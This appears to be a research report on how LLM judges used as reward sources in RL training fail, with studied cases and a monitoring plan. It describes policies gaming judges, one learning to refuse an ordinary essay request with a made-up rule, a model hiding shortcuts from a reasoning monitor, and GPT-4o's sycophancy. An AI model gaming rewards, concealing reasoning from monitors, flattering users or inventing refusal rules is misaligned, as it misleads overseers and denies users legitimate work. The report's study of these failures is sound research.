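Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have seen the MATH-500 test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the text for 54.6% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible contamination. Another explanation is that random updates sometimes reinforce skills the model already has. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of a model trained on identical answers and identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other.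 The contents of the prompt also made a large difference, even though the rewards did not depend on correctness.

Researchers still disagree about the cause, but whatever it is, a rising test score is weak evidence that the judge was good enough. A short comparison run with random rewards would show how much of the rise was due to the judge.

### Labels that get worse during training

The errors in these experiments followed a fixed rule. In *self-labelled* training, the policy answers each problem several times and its most common answer serves as the correct one, so the errors can change as the policy does. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that a policy trained this way with GRPO improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The accuracy of its labels had been falling steadily before the collapse. Training stayed stable when the researchers hid the wrong labels, so those labels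 were probably the main cause. Gupta and Joshi cite another run in which the accuracy of such rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

This is the closest published counterpart to judge drift, but it involves a feedback loop in which a worse policy produces worse labels, which make the policy worse again. If a separate judge changed because its provider released a new version, that change would not depend on the policy.

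A separate, fixed judge can also make more errors as a run goes on. Gupta and Joshi describe training on medical rubrics in which researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met. With a weak judge, the share of these that were marked wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. It seems that the strong judge applied the rubric accurately but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

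### Habits that fool a fixed judge

Controlled experiments confirm that a judge's error damages training only if the policy can produce what the judge overrates. Gupta and Joshi summarize one by Egashira and colleagues, who trained policies on arithmetic and built a fault into the checker. When the checker accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the trigger was instead an answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the policy gained too little from it.

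Real judges have faults of this kind that nobody planted. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of a policy's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct solution. In another, researchers ran the same setup ten times on maths problems, and five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers within about 170 steps. Checking beforehand that an empty answer earns nothing would have caught that fault. The other five runs survived, so a developer who tried the setup only once could easily have concluded the judge was safe.

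Plesner and colleagues also replaced their test results with a judge that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. This resembles a rubric with three criteria, except that running the tests gives a gold label for each. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and ended at 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of the passes, so the weak judge's problem was predicting passes on tests that the programs failed. Each judge had only one run, and the two differed in more than accuracy.

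#### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether how quickly a policy fools its judge depends more on how much more capable the judge is than the policy or on the judge's own accuracy. Wang trained policies with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems against eight judges, in 12 combinations with two to four runs each. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, and the independent check was accuracy on 200 other problems. The table shows five of the reward sources, with values before training and after 150 steps.

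| Source of the reward | 0.5B policy: accuracy | 0.5B policy: accepted by judge | 1.5B policy: accuracy | 1.5B policy: accepted by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B judge | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 0.65 → 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 0.33 → 0.25 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.69 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
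| Known correct answers | 0.33 → 0.32 | – | 0.61 → 0.65 | – |

The judges accepted more and more answers, while the policies' accuracy stayed flat or fell. The last row, where the policies trained on known answers, is needed to interpret this. On a larger set of 500 problems, the bigger policy gained 5.4 points from that training, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the 7B judge is weak evidence about that judge. Its fall to 0.09 under the weakest Qwen2.5 judge is stronger evidence of judge error, since the same training with correct rewards did no such harm.

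The accepted errors were often ordinary mistakes. The 7B judge accepted one solution in which every step was right until the final line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A filter for strange phrases or empty answers wouldn't have caught that error.

Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC tended to eventually accept a smaller share of wrong answers (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The theory that a judge is harder to fool when it is further ahead of its policy in capability did badly in two comparisons Wang had specified in advance. In one, the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner.

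Twelve combinations are too few to decide between the two theories, and Wang says the data can't formally separate them. The combinations also share judges and policies, so they aren't independent. Model family matters too. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different developers had similar AUCs of 0.83 to 0.89 with the smaller policy, but by the end of training they had been fooled into accepting between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they would originally have rejected.

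Wang also found that accuracy on the answers sampled during training can overstate how much a policy has improved. When the larger policy trained against the 3B Qwen judge, its accuracy with random sampling rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of its most probable answers rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more consistently. The same thing happened when the reward came from known correct answers, so this early rise comes from the training method rather than from a fooled judge.

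### When the outside check is fooled too

The longest of these experiments shows that an outside judge may not be independent enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard judge" to stand in for human preferences. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its ratings, from 0 to 9, of answers to general requests. Some of these small judges gave a rating straight away. Others reasoned first, and most of those had also learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps, and used the gold-standard judge to rate the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

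Nearly every policy ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. The gold-standard judge's ratings depended on the kind of training judge, and the usual reliability check would not have predicted how.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold-standard judge (alpha) | Gold-standard ratings late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, rates directly | 0.878 | Low |
| 14B, rates directly with a rubric | 0.897 | Low |
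| 4B, reasons first, never saw the gold-standard reasoning | 0.851 | Low |
| 4B, reasons first, learned from the gold-standard reasoning | 0.859 | High |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from the gold-standard reasoning | 0.893 | High |

With the judges that rated directly, training followed the usual pattern of reward hacking. The gold-standard ratings rose and then fell, while the training reward stayed near its maximum. Larger judges only delayed the fall. Neither a penalty for moving away from the starting model nor a rubric that the gold-standard judge had written for each prompt prevented it.

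The answers show that the two judges in the bottom rows only appeared to solve the problem. The Llama 3.1 8B policy had learned to refuse requests. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it wrote that platform rules forbade essays. It then added a line suggesting that its response had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and a made-up rule banning that specific request. Liu and colleagues read over 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's prompt several times to warn about this strategy, but the judge still gave high ratings.

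The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, this policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1. The other two policies scored lower.

Training on the gold-standard judge's reasoning may have given the small judges some of its blind spots, so a policy that fooled a small judge also fooled the gold-standard judge. The 4B judges in the table support this explanation, because they agreed with the gold-standard judge almost equally well, but only the one trained on its reasoning produced a policy that could fool it. GPT-4.1's failure suggests that many models share some blind spots.

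The error was systematic, and the judges' parameters stayed fixed during policy training. Under the reasoning judges, the gold-standard ratings rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then rose sharply as the policies learned their strategy. A 250-step experiment like Wang's would have ended before the sharp rise, so Wang's 7B judge may look safer than it would in a longer run.

These results also show that accuracy tests before training can't guarantee a good policy. Zhang, Li and colleagues had found that less accurate ratings could train better policies than more accurate yes-or-no verdicts. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges with alphas between 0.85 and 0.90 led to opposite gold-standard ratings, and the highest ratings went to refusals. People therefore have to read some of the answers, including those that every judge rates highly.

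### A late decline with more than one explanation

The run in *Autorubric* is closer to everyday rubric training. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the judge was a Gemini model that cost about $12 for 50 updates. The average rubric score peaked in the third pass through the data and fell in the last two.

On 81 separate prompts, the score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at step 25, the best of ten checkpoints. The researchers chose that checkpoint using the same prompts, so the 0.039 gain is probably somewhat too high. They then generated new answers from both versions of the policy and had a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, score them. The gain shrank to 0.023 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This check changed both the answers and the judge, so it can't show whether the policy had learned to score well with Gemini in particular.

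Other evidence is mildly encouraging. Answers became a third shorter on the separate prompts, so the policy wasn't raising its score by padding. The policy also did at least as well as before on eight of nine types of instruction in IFEval, which a program can grade, although the overall gain could be chance. Formatting and style improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet.

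The late decline isn't typical of reward hacking, in which the training judge's scores keep rising. The policy may have gotten worse after too many passes over about 320 prompts, or Gemini may have become stricter. As with the virtual try-on run, having the judge rescore saved answers would have been a cheap way to tell these explanations apart.

### Preferences passed on through rubrics and scores

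A policy can also learn a preference from its judge that accuracy checks on the judge missed. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, looked for rewordings of a judge's rubric that preserved its agreement with human preferences on a benchmark but lowered it on a different set of prompts, the target set. They found such rewordings for all four pairs of benchmark and target set. With Qwen3-14B as judge, agreement on the benchmarks fell by at most 0.7 percentage points and in three cases rose. On the target sets, it fell by up to 9.5 points for helpfulness and 27.9 for harmlessness.

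In blind comparisons with the originals, human readers and two language models tended to choose the new rubrics. But in one example, the new wording gave more weight to brevity, and the judge began to favour answers too short to be useful.

The researchers then used the judge's choices to train policies with *direct preference optimization*, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained under a reworded rubric with one trained under the original. DeepSeek-V3, the outside judge, preferred the reworded-rubric policy's answers in only 40.2% of helpfulness comparisons and 41.7% of harmlessness comparisons. Separate reward models gave similar results. Reworded-rubric policies trained and tested only on benchmark prompts, where the judge's agreement with people had held up, also lost, with win rates of 43.1% and 33.7%. A judge can agree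 with people equally often under two rubrics but disagree with them on different answers, and the policy learns from those disagreements.

The researchers deliberately searched for harmful wording, so the largest losses are weak evidence about ordinary edits. When they tuned rubrics only to do well on the benchmark, agreement on the other prompts changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. The experiment also compares two fixed rubrics. The judge labelled the pairs once, before training, and never scored the policy's new answers, so the effect in a GRPO run could be larger or smaller. The results are still a good reason to test a revised rubric on prompts from the actual run, including kinds of prompt that the pilot left out.

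*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a policy can inherit a much subtler bias from its judge, a preference for one animal. Kim and Choi told a judge that it loved the animal, or trained it to, and had it score lists of invented words or numbers written by a small policy. The policy trained with GRPO for 80 updates and saw no text from the judge. Each run was paired with another whose judge preferred a different animal, so that any change common to both runs cancelled out. The researchers then measured the probability each policy assigned to the two animals' names in answers about favourites.

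In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, including some where the policy wrote only numbers, the policy clearly moved towards the animal its own judge preferred. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed just the difference between the two judges' scores, which is strong evidence that the preference reached the policy through the scores.

The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two names by about 7% between the twin runs, and in several versions the policy's answers hardly changed. The reward was the probability that the judge would have written the list, which carries far more information about the judge than a rubric score built from ten yes-or-no verdicts. Kim and Choi report that a judge's liking for rude, harsh or persuasive answers can spread to the policy's answers in the same way. They detected no transfer when the judge and the policy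 came from different model families, so using a judge from another family may offer some protection.

In both studies, the judge's preference was systematic and stayed the same throughout training. If a provider replaced the judge halfway through a run, the new version could have different preferences, including some on subjects the rubric doesn't cover.

### Two cases from production

Developers have also reported scoring errors in training commercial models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would look like a success on a monitoring chart. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning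 a shortcut.

In the other case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

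Both errors were systematic and came from changes to the reward, not from a judge drifting on its own. The GPT-4o case resembles a change in how a judge weights its criteria, since each part of the reward may have worked as intended while the balance between the parts shifted.

Cases like these prove that scoring errors can get past an experienced developer's checks and change a large model's behaviour, and they show which checks failed. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and could only say what it believed had happened. They also cannot show how common such errors are, because developers decide which ones to publish and never notice some of them.

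### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies judge drift independently. In most of them, the judge or the faulty labels stayed fixed, and in self-labelled training the standard changed only because the policy did. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether a gradual change in a judge does more harm than a constant error of the same average size.

Repeating one long run under four conditions could answer this question. The experiment would need two versions of a judge that weigh the criteria differently, because GRPO would cancel a uniform change in severity. Each group of eight answers would go to only one version for scoring.

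| Condition | Share of groups scored by the new version |
|---|---|
| Old judge | 0% throughout |
| New judge | 100% throughout |
| Drift | Rises steadily from 0% to 100% |
| Mixture without drift | 50% at every update |

The last two conditions, mixture and drift, use each version of the judge for half of the groups, so a consistent difference between their final policies would come from the order alone. If the drift policy resembles the mixture policy, a developer can worry mainly about the judge's average error. If it resembles the policy trained with the new judge, the standard at the end of training matters most, and a late change is more dangerous than an early one.

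The policy, prompts and training settings would be the same in all four conditions. Outcomes would have to be measured against known answers and by experts who don't know which policy wrote each response, given how easily Liu and colleagues' policy deceived two strong judges. The runs should last at least 1,000 updates, because that policy took most of that time to find its strategy. Each condition needs several repeats, since identical runs can differ as much as the five that collapsed and the five that didn't.

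With four repeats of each condition, the example run would need 16 × 5.12 million verdicts, or about 82 million. At *Autorubric*'s price, these would cost around $10,000, not counting the training or the experts' time.

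## Correcting scores and deciding when to stop

A developer who finds a scoring error during a run has to choose a remedy without results from such an experiment. Each remedy removes only one kind of error.

| Error | Remedy | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between calls | Average repeated scores | The judge's own preferences |
| A change in severity | Recalibrate on anchors | Changes in how answers rank |
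| Preferences peculiar to one judge | Add judges from other developers | Errors that all the judges share |
| A change in how the judge weighs criteria | Restore the old judge and rescore | Updates already made |
| Input shift | Collect new gold labels, then revise the rubric or judge | Habits the policy has already learned |

Neither averaging nor majority voting can remove a judge's bias, because the bias is the same in every call. Suppose the acceptance rates from the earlier closing-line example apply to each call separately: 90% for failing answers that end with "seek help if needed", 10% for other failing answers and 80% for good ones. A majority of five independent calls accepts 99%, 1% and 94% of these answers. If one failing answer in 20 has the closing line, the overall false-positive rate falls from 14% to 6%. But failing answers with the closing line still pass more often than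 good answers, so the line can still spread.

### Recalibrating on anchors

Recalibration converts a judge's scores to another scale, using answers that have scores on both. Suppose a provider replaces the judge, and the developer has average scores from both versions for five anchors. (A real check needs more.) The new judge averages 0.50 and the old one averaged 0.60, so the simplest correction adds 0.10. Fitting a straight line instead gives

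$$\text{old score} \approx -0.15 + 1.5 \times \text{new score}$$

| Anchor | Old score | New score | New score + 0.10 | Error | Line | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.08 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.08 | 0.45 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.02 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.75 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.12 | 0.90 | −0.02 |

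The constant correction gets the average exactly right, but it overrates weak answers and underrates strong ones because the new judge uses a narrower range. The line also corrects for the narrower range, so a new answer that scores 0.65 would become 0.825 on the old scale.

The developer should then check the remaining errors, or residuals, on anchors that weren't used in the fit. If they are no larger than the differences between repeated calls, the line is good enough. If long answers come out too high and short ones too low, the new judge weighs answers differently from the old one. A conversion based only on the score can't fix this, because two answers of different lengths with the same new score need different corrections. Fitting to the old judge's scores also preserves its mistakes, so gold labels are a better target if the team has enough of them.

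Plain GRPO cancels a linear correction within a group, so recalibration mainly helps when scores are compared across groups or when two versions of the judge have each scored part of the same group.

Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, corrected a judge's scores with a straight line and with a small neural network that can fit a curve. The judge was simulated, and its scores were off by an average of 0.71 points on a scale from 1 to 5. With 100 anchors, both methods brought the average to within 0.08 points of the reference. With 1,500 anchors, the typical error on a single answer was 0.36 points for the line and 0.32 for the network. The line stopped improving after roughly 30 to 50 anchors because it can't fit a curve. The simulated distortion was a smooth curve, which suits the network, so its advantage could be smaller with a real judge.

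Morandi also warns against evaluating a correction by its average error. A program that gave every answer the average gold score would have no average error, but in GRPO all the answers in each group would tie. If the fitted slope from judge scores to human scores falls below about 0.3, Morandi advises investigating the judge's prompt instead of correcting further, because the scores contain little information about quality.

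#### How recalibration fared on real version changes

Zhang and Yang fitted a straight-line correction to 24 anchors for each of their Qwen and Gemma judges and required it to explain two-thirds of the average gap on other proposals. It failed for both families. The old Gemma's anchor scores fell within a two-point range, too narrow to estimate a slope. Refitting on 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically repaired over three-quarters of Qwen's average gap, but Gemma's correction still failed in 77% of attempts with 80 proposals. For both families, even a line fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in the gap across proposals.

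The new Gemma scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did, but strong proposals 0.43 higher. On average, it scored proposals only 0.11 lower. Adding 0.11 to every score would still leave weak proposals 0.69 too low, and would leave strong ones 0.54 too high instead of 0.43.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge takes over. It asks three questions in order:

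1. Do more than half the scores have the same value, or do clearly good and clearly flawed answers score almost alike? If so, don't use the new judge.
2. Do the two versions rank answers less consistently than each version does when it scores them twice? If so, rescore the answers or keep the old judge.
3. Do more than 10% of answers change sides at the pass mark? If so, recalibrate.

They describe these thresholds as conventions, set after they had seen some of the data. All three of their open-model replacements changed rankings more than repeat scoring did, including the Qwen replacement, which mostly changed severity. A team that applied the second test strictly would therefore rescore often. Recalibration did help with the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, cutting disagreement at the pass mark from 33% to 19% of proposals.

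### Using several judges

A second judge can cancel the first one's consistent errors if it doesn't share them, but that condition is hard to meet. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) compared several judges by training Qwen3-4B-Base with each one, keeping the rubrics fixed and changing only the judge. They trained on the medical and scientific questions from Gunjal and colleagues for 100 updates, using groups of eight answers. GPT-4o-mini then graded the finished policies on the English part of HealthBench.

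| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average without disputed answers | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, without disputed answers | 0.364 |

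Changing only the judge moved the score by 4.3 percentage points, about half of what training with the best single judge added to the untrained model's score. On GPQA Diamond, policies trained with single judges scored from 0.345 to 0.406.

#### Confidence weights and disputed answers

The method in the last row is called RaRE, for "Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles". Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5. Instead of taking only the rating that the judge prints, the software reads the probability of each digit. From these it calculates judge $j$'s expected rating $E_j$ and the variance $V_j$ around it, then combines the judges:

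$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_j c_j E_j}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+V_j}$$

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, while another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The second judge has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 1 and half the weight of the first. The combined rating is (4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

The second part of the method stops disputed answers from directly affecting the update. If the judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than a set share of the scale, the software replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the group's undisputed answers, which makes its advantage zero. The threshold for medicine was 30% of the scale, or 1.2 points. The two judges in the example differ by 1 point, so the answer's reward would not be replaced.

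RaRE beat the best single judge by 2.5 points on HealthBench. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded the same answers, RaRE still led by 2.3 points. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone scored 3.1 points lower with the new grader, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini had overrated a policy trained to maximise its scores.

On GPQA Diamond, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not significant over five training runs. Liu and colleagues also evaluated one policy per method with ten different orders of the answer choices. RaRE scored 39.3% and the best single-judge policies scored 38.4%, and this difference was not significant either.

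The HealthBench result is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs. On a smaller set of HealthBench prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of answers dropped and 0.330 with 5% dropped. Dropping 2% of answers is unlikely to lower the score that much, so chance differences between runs may be as large as RaRE's advantage.

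#### Why the plain average fell short

A policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's ratings scored 0.307, between the scores of the policies trained with each judge alone. A plain average gives the weaker judge the same weight as the better one. If two judges make independent errors with variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, their average has an error variance of $(v_1+v_2)/4$. This is smaller than the better judge's $v_1$ only if $v_2$ is less than three times $v_1$, and shared errors make the condition stricter. The earlier projection of high reliability for five judges was based on the assumption that all five were equally good.

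An average also hides disagreement. An answer rated 5 and 1 gets the same reward as an answer that both judges rate 3, although at least one judge must be badly wrong about the first. Liu and colleagues attribute most of RaRE's gain to removing such answers, but their results are mixed. When GPT-4o-mini alone supplied the reward, dropping the answers on which it and DeepSeek disagreed raised the score only from 0.339 to 0.342. A plain average of the same two judges, also without disputed answers, scored 0.295.

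#### What dropping answers may cost

The disputes usually ran in one direction. In four further runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, the method dropped 25% of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini had rated 99.6% of the dropped answers higher than DeepSeek had. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric required the answer to say no. The policy's answer said that overriding the refusal could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

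DeepSeek was right, but dropping the answer set its advantage to zero when it should have been negative. Liu and colleagues warn that the method can discard exactly the cases where one judge detects a safety problem that the other misses. A phrase that fools one of two judges would stop earning a reward, but the policy wouldn't learn to avoid it. Since one judge was almost always more lenient, a developer could first recalibrate both to a common scale, then send a sample of the remaining disagreements to an expert.

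Neither judge can correct an error that both make or that comes from the rubric. On HealthBench's questions about definite emergencies, all five policies trained with a single judge and both policies trained with ensembles scored below the untrained model.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. RaRE's two judges cost $4.46 for 6,400 answers, while GPT-4o as a single judge cost $18.42, and the policy trained with it scored 0.335.

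### Correcting the update for known error rates

A developer who knows how often a judge errs can correct the reward itself. For yes-or-no rewards, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the judge's reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If a judge has a true-positive rate of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, the corrected score is 1.06 for a pass and −0.12 for a fail. Good answers then score 1 on average and bad answers score 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

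This correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip dividing by the standard deviation or divide by an estimate of what it would be without errors. Without the division, using one pair of error rates for every prompt multiplies all advantages by $1/J$, where $J$ is the denominator above. This can restore the strength of a weakened signal relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model, but it can't change which answers in a group the update favours.

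With real reward models, the correction raised accuracy on school maths problems by 2.3 to 6.7 points in the version without division, and by 2.7 and 2.8 points in the version with division. Other runs corrected the reward but kept the ordinary division, which in theory should match uncorrected training exactly. Their accuracy differed from uncorrected training by −3.7 and +0.8 points, so chance variation between runs may account for gains of 2 or 3 points.

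The error rates came from one sample taken before training. If $J$ falls from 0.85 to 0.45 during the run, a correction that still divides by 0.85 produces updates 53% as large as they should be, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. If $J$ becomes negative, which Rad and colleagues identify as the point where training favours bad answers, the outdated correction leaves the updates in the wrong direction.

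Re-estimating the rates takes many labels. El Mansouri and colleagues prove a formula for how many are enough. To estimate $J$ to within 10% with 95% confidence, it gives about 1,200 good and 1,200 bad answers when $J$ is 0.85, and about 4,300 of each when $J$ is 0.45. The bound is cautious, but the required sample grows rapidly as the judge gets worse.

A *forward correction* needs only the rate at which the judge rejects good answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a version that estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejections to a second checker. Both methods assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is good. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong maths labels, which broke this assumption. It also brought no consistent gain on the human errors in their database queries. For exploitable errors, a developer has to change the judge or the rubric.

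### Repairing the judge during the run

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), MiniMax's report on one of its reasoning models, describes such a repair. The company's generative reward model favoured long answers. MiniMax had varied the lengths in its training data, added adversarial examples and refined the model's architecture, but these precautions often failed once reinforcement learning began. It therefore monitored length bias throughout training and recalibrated the reward model as soon as the policy started to exploit that bias. The report doesn't give a threshold for recalibrating or the number of recalibrations, so it is better evidence of what one developer found necessary than of how well the method works.

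Length is worth monitoring because it is easy to measure. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 97% of answers from the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b reached a 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training. Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini run halved the average length without lowering the score.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied when to rewrite a judge's prompt. They use "judge drift" to mean a fixed judge's loss of accuracy as its inputs change, which this report calls input shift. Their judges rated customer-service chats from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. After each chat, the system received the correct human rating, and at six scheduled points it used recent ratings to improve the prompt. The researchers changed the mix of good and bad chats after the 214th of 500 chats.

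Rewriting the prompt reduced the judge's error, but it also fitted the prompt to recent cases. With GPT-5.4-nano as judge and mostly low ratings before the change, one method of rewriting the rubric had an error 58% below the original prompt's just before the change, 12% above it just after, and 25% below it by the end. In all 12 combinations of judge and method, the rewritten prompts lost some of their advantage immediately after the change but finished ahead of the original, though most didn't regain their earlier lead.

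Rewriting the prompt when errors rose usually worked better than rewriting it on a schedule. The most responsive rule triggered a rewrite when the average error over the last 20 chats reached 0.4 points. For the rubric method, it cut the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47. Less responsive rules did worse, and one was slightly worse than the schedule. These tests had only three repeats per condition, and the correct rating was always available immediately. In a training run, expert labels arrive late and cover few answers, so a rule based on 20 labels would often react to random variation. A team should also test each new prompt on older hard cases, because a prompt tuned to the latest batch may fail on them.

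Gupta and Joshi report that retraining a judge on phrases known to fool it prevented all eight collapses in one set of experiments, though a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judge. In another experiment, replacing the faulty checker with a trusted one every tenth step kept learning from stalling, but it still slowed. Preventing collapse required the trusted checker every second step. Expert labels every 100 updates are far too sparse to steer the policy in this way, so their main use is to show when to intervene.

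### A plan for the example run

Before update 1, the team pins the judge by storing every part of it under one version number. If the judge is available only through a provider, the team uses a dated version and saves all the judge's scores on the anchors. The team saves the policy every 25 updates and holds a full review every 100.

| Check | Extra verdicts | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot and test of the run's software | 18,000 | 0.4% |
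| Five hidden anchors in every update | 50,000 | 1.0% |
| All 500 anchors at each of ten reviews | 50,000 | 1.0% |
| Second judge on one group per update | 80,000 | 1.6% |
| Total | 198,000 | 3.9% |

These checks would cost about $25 at the price per verdict in *Autorubric*. Expert time costs far more. At each review, experts label 100 random answers and 20 of the highest-scoring ones on all ten criteria. They also compare 100 pairs of answers, one from the current policy and one from an earlier checkpoint, without seeing the rubric or knowing which is which. This comparison can expose a fault in the rubric. The experts make 15,000 labeling decisions and 1,000 comparisons in total, including the pilot. That is nearly 120 hours of work at 20 seconds per decision and two minutes per comparison.

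The team agrees on the following rules before training, when nobody yet has a rising reward to defend.

| Finding | Action | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor alarm, and wrong acceptances are up by less than 10 percentage points since the pilot | Continue | Judgement call, close to the margin of error with 100 labels |
| The anchors' average has moved, but their ranking is as stable as in repeated calls | Continue, recalibrate the charts, and rescore answers used for filters or for choosing a checkpoint | Measured in the pilot |
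| The anchors' ranking has changed by more than it does in repeated calls | Pause, restore the old judge, and return to the last policy saved before the change | Measured in the pilot; the size of change worth a return is a judgement call |
| Wrong acceptances are up by 10 points or more, and a second batch of 100 labels confirms it | Pause, revise the criterion, and return to a policy saved before the habit spread | Judgement call |
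| More than half of all groups tie | Read the answers: finish if they are good, otherwise repair the judge or add criteria | Judgement call |
| $J$ is zero or negative on a common kind of prompt | Stop training on those prompts | Zero follows from the theory; what counts as common is a judgement call |
| Experts prefer the earlier policy in at least 60 of 100 pairs, twice in a row | Stop and keep the earlier policy | Judgement call; one such result has about a 3% chance if the two policies are equally good |

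Estimating $J$ requires enough bad answers, which become scarce if training goes well, so the team may have to pool labels from several reviews or look specifically for failures.

Returning to an earlier policy means repeating little training if the team notices the problem early. The anchor alarm sounds after 16 updates in the fastest case calculated. With a policy saved every 25 updates, the team then repeats at most about 41 updates, or 4% of the run's verdicts. If only a full review detects the change, the team could have to repeat up to 125 updates, or 12.5%. If the old judge is no longer available, its replacement has to pass the pilot before training resumes, and the team rescores the saved policies' answers so that every score on the chart comes from the same judge.
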